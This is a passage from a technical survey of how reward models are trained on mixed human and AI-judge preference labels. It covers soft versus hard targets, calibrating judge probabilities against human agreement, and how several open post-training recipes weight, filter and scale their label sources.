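The paper illustrates its argument with a simulated choice among 100 actions whose reward increases linearly. The training data were concentrated around one low-reward action and one high-reward action. With ordinary soft targets, the trained policy's most likely action was still in the low-reward region. With hard labels or GDPO, the policy shifted toward high rewards. The experiments on language models used labels from PaLM 2 and showed consistent gains, which were largest when most labels were modestly confident.

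GDPO has a disadvantage for a mixed dataset because it sets no target margin. The loss on a single pair keeps falling as the margin grows, as it does with a hard label, so GDPO cannot place two sources on one scale. The bandit result also partly reflects the strength of optimization. If a reward on the human scale moves the policy too little, a smaller λ moves it further without changing the relative size of the margins.

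### When the judge is more or less certain than people

Soft targets avoid the exaggeration caused by rounding. If a judge gives A a 65% chance of winning on many similar pairs and the developer always records the more probable winner, A wins every time in the labels. Training on the probabilities instead keeps the win rate at 65%.

Soft targets don't correct a difference between the judge's confidence and people's agreement. On the pairs where people choose A 65% of the time and the judge gives it 95%, the soft target corresponds to a margin of 2.94. Hard verdicts sampled from the judge's probabilities would lead to the same margin, because on average they have the same effect on the loss. Soft targets only remove the sampling noise, so mixing them with human labels distorts the margins just as plain pooling does.

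Lee and colleagues mixed human and AI labels without this kind of correction. The resulting language model beat the starting model in 71% of comparisons, compared with 74% for the model trained on human labels alone. That difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no evidence either way about the effect of differences in scale.

A judge can also be too uncertain. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on soft labels from the 7-billion- and 30-billion-parameter versions of the open language model LLaMA. In one example, the smaller judge gave two similar answers probabilities of 42% and 58%, and about 60% of its labels were even closer to a tie. The reward model trained on these labels had very weak preferences. The larger judge's labels were far more polarized.

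Yang and colleagues tested the reward models on 2,000 pairs labeled by people. The table shows how often each model scored the human choice higher and the average probability it gave that choice.

| Judge | Helpfulness: accuracy | Helpfulness: probability | Harmlessness: accuracy | Harmlessness: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 60.6% | 50.8% | 35.6% | 49.2% |
| LLaMA 30B | 66.2% | 55.1% | 45.7% | 48.9% |

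If each model's confidence were the same on every helpfulness pair, the averages would imply a confidence of 54% for the model trained on the smaller judge's labels and 66% for the other. The first model's confidence corresponds to a margin of 0.15, but its accuracy of 60.6% would justify 0.43. The other model's margin is about the right size. This calculation is rough because real confidence varies from pair to pair. On harmlessness, both models agreed with people less than half the time, and multiplying their margins by a positive number would not correct that.

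Mixing human labels with judge probabilities closer to 50% shrinks the reward model's margins. If the judge gives A 54% where people choose it 65% of the time, equal numbers of the two kinds of label give an average target of 59.5% and a margin of 0.38, compared with 0.62 from human labels alone.

Yang and colleagues' method, RLCD, doesn't use a judge. It generates one response with a prompt that encourages a quality such as harmlessness and the other with a prompt that discourages it, then labels the first as the winner. Reward models trained on these hard labels had more polarized preferences. At 7 billion parameters, people clearly preferred the language models trained with RLCD, but at 30 billion the two methods were nearly level on helpfulness. RLCD changes both the labels and the responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of soft labels.

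### Dividing the judge's log-odds

A developer with an anchor set can convert the judge's probabilities to the human scale before training. Suppose the judge gives its preferred response 95% on a set of pairs, and people agree with its choice on 70% of them. The judge's log-odds are 2.94 and the human log-odds are 0.85, so dividing the judge's log-odds by 3.48 makes the two match on average. The developer then divides the log-odds of the judge's other probabilities by the same number.

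| Judge's probability | Log-odds | After dividing by 3.48 | Calibrated target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.12 | 53% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.32 | 79% |

If the anchor set covers a range of judge probabilities, the developer can use temperature scaling, which chooses the divisor T that minimizes the log loss of σ(log-odds / T) on the human labels. The developer can check the fit by grouping the pairs by the judge's probability. If T = 3.48 is right at every probability, people should agree with about 60% of the verdicts to which the judge gave 80%.

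The estimate is imprecise when the anchor set is small. In the 95% example with 100 anchor pairs, an error of up to one standard deviation in the measured agreement would put the divisor between about 2.7 and 4.6. With 1,000 pairs, the range is about 3.2 to 3.8.

Dividing the log-odds by β_J and putting β_J into the loss as a dataset-specific temperature give the same margin on an isolated pair, but they give the judge different amounts of influence. With divided targets, the earlier calculation for small gaps gives the judge a share of

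n_J / (n_J + n_H)

of the learned direction, so its influence depends only on how many labels it supplies. A judge that is three times as consistent as the crowd and labels half the pairs gets a 50% share. Plain pooling would give it 75%, and a correct β_J in the loss would give it 90%. If the judge and the crowd have the same tastes, this wastes information, because a precise probability counts for no more than one noisy human pick. If their tastes differ, the smaller share limits the damage.

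### Where a single divisor fails

The 70% in the example is an average. Suppose the judge gives 95% on both coding and writing pairs, and people agree with it 85% of the time on coding and 55% on writing. The right margins are 1.73 for coding and 0.20 for writing, which require divisors of 1.7 and 14.7. A single divisor of 3.48 gives both domains a margin of 0.85, which is about half the right margin for coding and four times the right margin for writing. A calibration check on the whole anchor set would show no error, because the average target and the average agreement are both 70%. Fitting a separate divisor for each domain fixes this if each domain has enough human labels.

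Low agreement can also come from a bias. Suppose people agree with the judge's 95% verdicts 90% of the time when its choice is the shorter response, and 50% of the time when its choice is the longer one. If the two cases are equally common, the average is again 70%. Dividing by 3.48 still leaves a margin of 0.85 in favor of the longer response on pairs where people are evenly split. More human labels would make the divisor more precise but wouldn't remove the preference for length, because a divisor never changes which response wins. Removing that preference would require adding a length term to the calibration, like the bias function ψ described earlier.

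In the most extreme case, the judge gives B 95% on pairs where 65% of people choose A. No positive divisor can reverse the judge's preference, so the best fit is an infinite divisor, which sets every target to 50%. Mixed with an equal number of human labels, these targets lower the average win rate for A from 65% to 57.5% and its margin from 0.62 to 0.30. On such pairs, the developer does better to drop the judge's labels than to flatten them.

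Calibration can also fail when the responses change. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a 26-billion-parameter judge from their company, FuturixAI, that estimates the probability that a math solution is correct. They averaged its probabilities over different orders of the answer options, then adjusted the log-odds with a multiplier and an added constant, both fitted to 1,024 labeled solutions from other models.

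(The constant makes sense for a single solution. On a preference pair, the log-odds must change sign when the responses swap places, and a constant would prevent this.)

They froze the fit and used the calibrated probability as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Its accuracy on 500 held-out math problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the actual answers raised it to 76.9%, and training on random rewards raised it by less than one percentage point. They also compared their judge with one that uses the same underlying model but reads the probabilities of the next word, applying the same averaging and fitting to both. On the solutions that the small model wrote during training, their judge had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the next-word judge.

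When they trained only on 1,758 problems that the small model mostly failed, the fit no longer held, and the judge's average probability was 0.28 on solutions that were right 17% of the time. The two fitted numbers came from solutions with a different mix of right and wrong answers. The same could happen with a reward model, because reinforcement learning gradually produces responses unlike those in the anchor set. However, the test covered answers that are either right or wrong, and the company was evaluating its own product.

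### Judges that reason before answering

Many judges write out their reasoning before they choose, and that reasoning usually states which response is better. The probability the judge then gives to either response is therefore close to 0 or 1. It measures how firmly the choice follows from that reasoning, but the judge might choose the other response if it reasoned again.

*Constitutional AI* reports this problem when the model is asked to think step by step. Without a correction, the models trained on the resulting probabilities learned to give more extreme responses. The paper therefore clamps the probabilities, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. Limits of 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limits of 40% and 60% helped more, so the main results use the narrower range.

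Almost every probability was near 0 or 1, so clamping to 40–60% turned nearly every label into either 40% or 60%. In effect, the reward model trained on hard verdicts with a fixed target margin of 0.41. The limits came from trial and error, so the targets are not calibrated to human agreement. PaLM 2 matched about 70% of human harmlessness labels in Lee and colleagues' tests with reasoning, which would justify a margin of 0.85. The judges and prompts differ, so this doesn't show that 60% was too low for *Constitutional AI*.

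Clamped targets also conflict with one another. A 60% target implies a score margin of 0.41. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all with that target, the best-fitting scores have margins of 0.27 for the first two pairs and 0.54 for the third, so none of the three matches its target.

Tighter limits improved results, as one would expect if the AI labels had been producing margins too large to mix with the human ones. But clamping also discourages memorization, and the paper doesn't separate the two effects.

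A developer can measure the judge's uncertainty by sampling its reasoning several times. Suppose the judge prefers A in 7 of 10 samples and each time gives a final probability of 99% to the response it picked. A single sample then gives a target for A of 99% or 1%, which corresponds to a margin of 4.60 or −4.60. The average over all ten is 69.6%, which corresponds to a margin of 0.83.

Because the loss is linear in q, errors in the targets cancel out across many similar pairs, so a few samples per pair can be enough. Dividing the log-odds isn't linear, and a unanimous vote has infinite log-odds. If a judge picks A 90% of the time, four samples will all be A 66% of the time. A common fix is to add half a vote to each side, which turns four votes out of four into 4.5 out of 5, or 90%, and sixteen out of sixteen into 16.5 out of 17, or 97%.

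Sampling doesn't remove the need for human labels. Many of the judges in the earlier repeat tests gave nearly the same verdict every time, so their average verdict would still be close to 0 or 1. If a judge provides only verdicts, the simplest calibrated target is its measured rate of agreement with human labels. With 70% agreement, every response the judge prefers gets a target of 70%, which is label smoothing with α estimated from data.

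Sampling can also make the judge less accurate. When Lee and colleagues took one sample, with the judge always choosing the most probable next word, it matched 78.0% of human labels on summaries. When they averaged the judge's probabilities over 16 randomly sampled chains of reasoning, agreement fell to 76.2% at the lowest sampling temperature and 72.8% at the highest. Using 4 samples instead of 16 made little difference. They suggest that random sampling produces worse reasoning. They scored only which summary the averaged probabilities favored, so their results don't show whether those probabilities were closer to the rate at which people agreed. A log loss on the human labels would have tested that.

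### Probabilities from several judges

Averaging over different judges captures disagreements that repeated samples from one judge miss. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) study a "jury" of language models that ranks texts such as summaries. They average the judges' probabilities over both orders of each pair, then fit Bradley-Terry scores to them. They show that fitting all the judges' probabilities together gives the same scores as averaging the judges first, so the fit implicitly applies one calibration to the whole jury.

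Two judges with β values of 1 and 4 produce the same stretched margins as the earlier mix of a crowd and a judge with those values, so soft targets don't remove the distortion.

Qian and colleagues give each judge its own spread s_k, so that judge k's probability for response i over response j is

σ((r_i − r_j) / s_k)

This is the dataset-specific temperature again, with β = 1 / s_k and soft targets in place of verdicts. The method, BT-σ, learns the spreads together with the scores and needs no human labels. On public benchmarks of generated text, it consistently ranked the texts better than averaging did, and it also did better than adjusting each judge with a temperature fitted to human labels.

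The fitted spreads tracked a separate measure of consistency, which counts how often a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Without human labels, however, the spreads measure judges only relative to one another, so BT-σ could not detect it if the whole jury were four times as certain as people.

The same work explains why hard labels sometimes give better rankings than soft ones. If a single set of scores fits a judge's probabilities, rounding them doesn't change the ranking. If no single set fits, a model trained on the probabilities has to reconcile their sizes as well as their directions, and the sizes may be mostly noise. Hard labels keep only the directions, which is a reason to prefer them when only the order matters, as in best-of-n sampling.

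### Soft labels corrected with human data

*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) compares soft and hard AI labels in social science. The researchers asked three language models to classify texts in three datasets of news sentences, online comments and protest reports. Each model gave a probability for every category. The researchers made a hard label from the same answer by keeping only the most probable category, so the two versions differed only in whether they kept the full set of probabilities. They then used the labels to estimate how the categories vary, for example between left-leaning and centrist news outlets.

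Without human labels, the soft version had a lower error in only five of the nine combinations of model and dataset. With a few hundred human annotations and a prediction-powered correction, it had a lower error in all nine, by 3.4% to 20.8%. When a small model fitted to the human labels made the correction, the soft version again had a lower error in all nine, but by only 0.6% to 4.1%.

The difference is clearest for the open model Qwen3-32B. On the news sentences, its uncorrected probabilities had an error of 16.80 percentage points, compared with 12.27 for its hard labels. After the prediction-powered correction, the errors were 9.82 for the probabilities and 12.40 for the hard labels. The probabilities contained more information about people's judgments, but they were on the wrong scale for direct use.

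A small example shows why correction favors the judge's probabilities over its hard labels. Suppose a judge assigns its choice a probability of 55% on half of the pairs and 95% on the rest, and people agree with it at exactly those rates. The hard labels are the same for both halves, so the difference between a human label and the judge's label has a variance of 0.19. Using the probabilities instead lowers the variance to 0.15, so the same number of human labels gives a more precise correction. If the judge's probabilities didn't track human agreement, keeping them would not help.

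Wang and Li estimated a few regression coefficients and did not train a reward model. For a reward model, the corresponding step is to replace the judge's verdict with q in both judge terms of the corrected loss, which makes the correction on each anchor pair (q − y_human) · m. The correction shrinks when the judge was unsure, but a flexible network could still memorize the anchor pairs, so the safeguards used with hard labels are still needed.

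## What open post-training recipes do

Several developers have described their post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, in enough detail that readers can check whether they use dataset-specific temperatures or calibrated judge probabilities.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models that Skywork AI trained on a very large mixture of human and AI labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a small NVIDIA dataset labeled entirely by people. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, which learns from ratings as well as picks. *Tulu 3* (2024) documents an open family of language models whose preference labels come from an AI judge. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) covers another open family,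 whose reward model receives a different instruction for each domain. The table also includes the earlier mixture by Xiong and colleagues.

| Recipe | Labelers | Size | Labels and loss | Weights, margins, temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | People, and AI judges shown human-labeled examples | 26 million pairs, selected from 40 million | Hard labels, Bradley-Terry | None |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | People, 3 to 5 per pair | 7,118 pairs | Hard labels with a strength from 1 to 3, three versions of Bradley-Terry | Strength used as a weight or a margin |
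| ArmoRM | People, GPT-4 and others | About 585,000 rated examples and 1 million pairs | Squared error on ratings, then Bradley-Terry on hard labels | One learned β for all pairs |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 271,409 pairs (8B model), 334,302 (70B) | Hard labels from averaged ratings, DPO | λ divided by response length |
| InternLM2 | Not broken down | Up to 2.4 million pairs | Hard labels, modified Bradley-Terry | Lower weight on pairs the model already gets right |
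| Xiong and colleagues | GPT-4 for 53% | About 528,000 pairs | Hard labels, Bradley-Terry | None |

### One judge for every pair

Tülu 3 avoids the mismatch by using almost no human labels. For each prompt, four models write a response, and GPT-4o rates each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average becomes the winner, and a random lower-rated one becomes the loser. Averages of 4 and 3.75 therefore produce the same hard label as averages of 5 and 1.

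With a single judge, a developer can correct the scale by changing λ, but the data don't show how often people would agree with GPT-4o. Some of the labels also did not come from comparing responses. In 19,890 of the pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its requirements, and the answer to the rewritten prompt was automatically labeled the loser.

The choice of judge mattered little. The Tülu team had five judges label the same 10,000 prompts and responses, then trained a model on each set of labels. Average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B to 57.3 with GPT-4o. The team also took prompts from existing datasets, including the human-labeled HelpSteer2, and generated new responses and new GPT-4o labels for them. Models trained on the new data did better than those trained on the original data. Because the responses changed along with the labels,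 this doesn't show that GPT-4o's labels were better than the human ones.

UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, so each prompt can yield several pairs. The team used this to expand the dataset from 64,000 pairs to 383,000, and average performance stayed about the same. In a mixture, the extra pairs would still increase the judge's influence. If a crowd supplied 64,000 labels and the judge were 2.4 times as consistent, the expansion would raise the judge's share of the influence from 71% to 93% under the small-gap formula for plain pooling.

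*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) simplifies the Tülu 3 recipe by dropping the judge, whose labels cost about $10,000. A small model writes every winning response and an even smaller one writes the losing response, so the labels are perfectly consistent. Mixing them with human labels would create an extreme version of the scale problem, because a reward model that learned to tell the two models' responses apart could keep increasing its margins on these pairs with no label to contradict it.

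### Human labels as a guide for AI judges

Liu and colleagues use human labels mainly to improve AI labels. Their first stage covers fewer than a million pairs and repeats the same steps eight times. Annotators label a "gold" set, and AI judges label a larger "silver" set. The researchers train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones. They then find unlabeled pairs similar to those the model got wrong and give them to the judges, with up to eight similar gold pairs as examples. Several language models judge each pair more than once, and the researchers combine each model's verdicts before combining the results across models.

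The second stage applies the resulting reward models to tens of millions of public pairs. If the best reward model from the first stage agrees with a pair's existing label, the researchers keep the pair. Otherwise, the AI judges decide. A separate filter uses a reward model trained only on gold labels and keeps pairs whose labels agree with that model and with either the judges or the best reward model.

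Fewer than 500,000 of the 26 million training pairs, or under 2%, went through full human verification. If the judges were 2.4 times as consistent as the annotators, the share formula would give the human labels less than 1% of the direct influence. The human labels' indirect influence is much larger. The table shows how average benchmark scores changed over the first stage in an early version of the project.

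| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by the reward model and AI judges, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

The type of human label also mattered. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised a reward model's score of 71.0 by 0.4. Labels from annotators who also had guidelines for each pair, search engines and language models raised it by 3.2. The second group still made the final decisions, but their labels are not independent of AI because they could consult language models.

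Liu and colleagues also tested how often different labelers matched the gold labels. On subjective pairs, AI judges without human guidance matched 63% of the gold labels, people working without AI tools matched 76%, and AI judges shown similar gold examples matched 84%. The guided judges may have learned what people prefer in general or the conventions of this project's trained annotators, who numbered fewer than 20. The researchers acknowledge that their structured protocol may miss minority preferences.

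They also say they did not ask for ratings of individual responses, which other work had found more effective, because they thought it impractical to hold people and language models to a shared standard. With pairwise labels, annotators don't need to agree on what a 7 out of 10 means, but people and models still differ in consistency.

### How filtering raises the margins

Skywork-Reward-V2 and HelpSteer2-Preference remove disagreement before training. Suppose the labelers of a public dataset chose A in 65 of 100 similar pairs. If the Skywork reward model prefers A, it accepts those 65 labels and sends the other 35 to the judges. If the judges choose A 95% of the time, they overturn about 33 of the 35. Dropping the overturned pairs leaves A with 65 wins out of 67, which raises the fitted margin from 0.62 to 3.48.

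Liu and colleagues also trained a version on all 40 million pairs, reversing the labels of those they had discarded. In the example, A would then win 98 of 100, for a margin of 3.89. This version scored 88.6 on average across seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for the same model trained on 26 million pairs. In a sample of the filtering decisions they checked, people agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversals. Those rates would justify average margins of about 1.8 and 2.4, so most of the decisions are right, but the fitted margins may be too large.

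HelpSteer2-Preference filtered out disagreement among its human annotators. They could call one response slightly better, better or much better than the other, but could not declare a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar answers for each pair and rounded the result to the nearest whole number. They dropped the 10% of tasks where even those three answers were far apart, and the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero. Weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, rose from 0.489 to 0.878.

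This filtering can triple a margin. Suppose three people compare two responses, each has a 65% chance of picking A, and each rates their pick "slightly better." A two-to-one split averages a third of a point, which rounds to zero, so the pair survives only if all three agree. All three pick A 27.5% of the time and B 4.3% of the time, so A wins 86.5% of the surviving pairs. That gives log-odds of 1.86, exactly three times the 0.62 for one person. Filtering human labels this way would bring their scale closer to an AI judge's, but neither scale would then match how often individual people agree.

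### Losses that use more than the winner

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared three losses on the HelpSteer2 pairs, where m is the strength of the preference and Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's:

Regular: −log σ(Δ)

Margin: −log σ(Δ − m)

Scaled: −m · log σ(Δ)

The margin version pushes the winner's reward further above the loser's when annotators express a stronger preference. In the 65% example, the fitted margin rises from 0.62 to 1.08 if every label has a strength of 1, and to 2.85 if every label has a strength of 3. The reward scale therefore depends on annotators' choice of words, which would be risky in a mixture of human and AI labels unless people and AI judges meant the same thing by "much better."

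The scaled loss reweights comparisons by preference strength. If all the preferences are equally strong, the fitted margin stays at 0.62. If the 65% who pick A all say "much better" and the 35% who pick B all say "slightly better," A gets 85% of the total weight and the margin is 1.72. Among 70-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, the one trained with the scaled loss reached 92.7% on RewardBench, and those trained with the other two losses reached 91.5%. The best model reached 94.1%. It was initialized from a model trained on ratings and trained with the scaled loss, and the change in its parameters was then extrapolated.

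InternLM2 reduces the weight of pairs that its reward model already predicts correctly. If P is the probability that the model gives to the labeled winner, the loss is

−(1 − 2 · max(0, P − ½))² · log P

The label has its full weight when P is 50% or less, a weight of 0.49 at 65%, and a weight of 0.01 at 95%. The InternLM2 team wanted to stop a large number of easy pairs from dominating training, but the loss also narrows the difference between consistent and inconsistent labelers. In the running example, the crowd's fitted margin rises from 0.62 to 0.73 and the judge's falls from 2.94 to 1.68, so neither margin matches the win rate in the labels any more. The ratio between them drops from 4.76 to 2.3.

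InternLM2 also penalizes scores as they approach −5 or 5, so that the developers don't have to retune reinforcement learning for each new reward model. The penalty rules out very large margins but would hardly change a margin of 2.94.

ArmoRM's first stage avoids the effect of consistency because it predicts ratings. Suppose people's ratings of A and B average 0.7 and 0.6 but vary widely, while GPT-4's ratings have the same averages and hardly vary. Predicting the average minimizes squared error, so the model learns a gap of 0.1 from either source. Differences in how the sources use the rating scale can still cause problems. HelpSteer's human ratings run from 0 to 4 and UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings from 1 to 10, and ArmoRM rescales both to run from 0 to 1. This aligns the ends of the scales, but GPT-4 may give a typical answer 8 out of 10 where people would give it 2 out of 4.

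### Telling the reward model where a pair came from

Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept ratings of similar qualities separate because different raters had followed different rubrics. Their reward model, ArmoRM, has 19 outputs, including one for helpfulness as rated by HelpSteer's annotators and another for helpfulness as rated by GPT-4. Each training example affects only the outputs for which it has a rating.

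To combine the outputs into one score, the researchers add a small network that reads the prompt and gives each output a nonnegative weight, with the weights adding up to 1. They first subtract a multiple of the verbosity output from each output, chosen so that the result no longer correlates with verbosity on UltraFeedback. They then train the weighting network on about a million hard-labeled pairs from ten datasets, with about a third of the pairs from UltraFeedback. The loss is the same as with dataset-specific temperatures, but it uses the combined score and a single learned β for all ten datasets. Because the datasets share β, the consistency of each source can again affect the weights. ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for the Bradley-Terry model on which it was built. The two models differ in their data, loss and structure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the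 benefit of separate outputs.

InternLM2 identifies the kind of pair in the input. Its reward model reads an instruction for the relevant domain before it reads the conversation, and the developers add the same instruction when they score responses during reinforcement learning. They call this a conditional reward model. In the notation used here, with s for the instruction, the model assumes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

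A temperature only rescales one shared set of scores, but a conditional model can give the same two responses unrelated scores under different instructions. On the pairs where 65% of people choose A and the judge chooses B 95% of the time, it could learn a margin for A over B of 0.62 under the human-label instruction and −2.94 under the judge instruction.

However, nothing puts the scores on a common scale. InternLM2's instructions distinguish domains, and the report does not give the number of pairs labeled by people. If people labeled writing and a judge labeled coding, their margins would still be mismatched.

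A developer could instead train the reward model with one instruction for human labels and another for AI labels, then always score responses using the human-label instruction. The AI labels would affect those scores only through the weights that both instructions share. As with a temperature, the developer would still need an anchor set to fix the scale on coding prompts that no person labeled.

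### No dataset-specific temperature in these six recipes

None of the six recipes documents using a separate temperature for each dataset or calibrating judge probabilities to human agreement. Six recipes from 2024 and 2025 are a small sample, so others may use either method. Newer recipes, such as those for OLMo 3 and the later Nemotron reward models, could differ.

ArmoRM comes closest to using a dataset-specific temperature. Replacing its single β with one for each of the ten datasets would add only nine parameters. The scale would also be easier to determine than in an ordinary reward model. ArmoRM's outputs are already in rating units and their weights must add up to 1, so the network could not double all its scores to offset a smaller β.

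In Tülu 3, the multiplier varies between pairs according to response length. Its version of direct preference optimization divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length, to counter the tendency of people and models to favor long answers. For two responses of equal length, this is the same as dividing λ by the length. A λ of 5 did best in the team's comparison, which gives an effective value of 0.1 for 50-token responses and 0.01 for 500-token ones. If people had labeled short answers and a judge long ones, the two sources would get different effective values of λ for reasons unrelated to their consistency.

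Some recipes already collect the repeated labels needed for soft targets. HelpSteer2-Preference has at least three human answers for most pairs. Its researchers discard a pair when two people slightly prefer B and one slightly prefers A, but they could keep it with a target of 33% for A. Liu and colleagues have repeated verdicts from several judges but reduce them to one winner. They could instead keep the vote share and calibrate it on their gold labels.

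### Why pooled hard labels can still score well

Most public benchmarks measure only ranking accuracy, so inflated margins don't lower a model's score. RewardBench v2 partly addresses this by adding margin requirements and a category for ties. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model trained on 26 million pairs scored 85.8 across all seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for INF-ORM, an older 70-billion-parameter model. In the ties category, however, Skywork scored 81.2 and INF-ORM 86.2.

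Benchmarks can also favor a particular judge's preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared their best model, trained on human labels, with an earlier Skywork model whose training data included GPT-4's judgments. The table shows each model's accuracy on the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, grouped by who decided the correct answer.

| Test set | Correct answer from | HelpSteer2-Preference | Earlier Skywork model |
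|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar manual | People | 76.1% | 78.3% |
| LLMBar neighbor | People | 88.8% | 89.6% |
| LLMBar natural | People | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| LLMBar GPTInst | GPT-4 | 87.0% | 97.8% |
| LLMBar GPTOut | GPT-4 | 72.3% | 91.5% |
| MT-Bench hard | GPT-4 | 75.7% | 86.5% |

The models' scores differ by at most 2.2 points where people decided the answer and by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 did. One possible explanation, according to the researchers, is the earlier model's exposure to GPT-4 labels. If they are right, giving an AI judge more influence over a mixture of labels can raise a reward model's benchmark score without making it better at predicting what people prefer.

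Plain pooling doesn't always give the best benchmark scores. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of the popular open preference datasets and another on all of them combined. The combined model averaged 68.9 across the seven benchmarks, half a point below the best single-dataset model. On a benchmark of human votes from Chatbot Arena, it scored 65.5, while a model trained only on 100,000 Arena votes scored 69.4. The Arena-trained model had the advantage of training on the same kind of votes as the test, and it averaged only 61.7 overall.

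Reinforcement learning does use the size of the margins. Liu and colleagues used the Skywork rewards to train the base version of Llama 3.1 8B after it had learned from example answers. Its average score on four chat benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 40.9, slightly above the 40.2 of Meta's official assistant version. Differences in scale between sources therefore didn't prevent a large gain. The researchers didn't train a second reward model with matched scales, so the experiment doesn't show how much more the language model could have gained.
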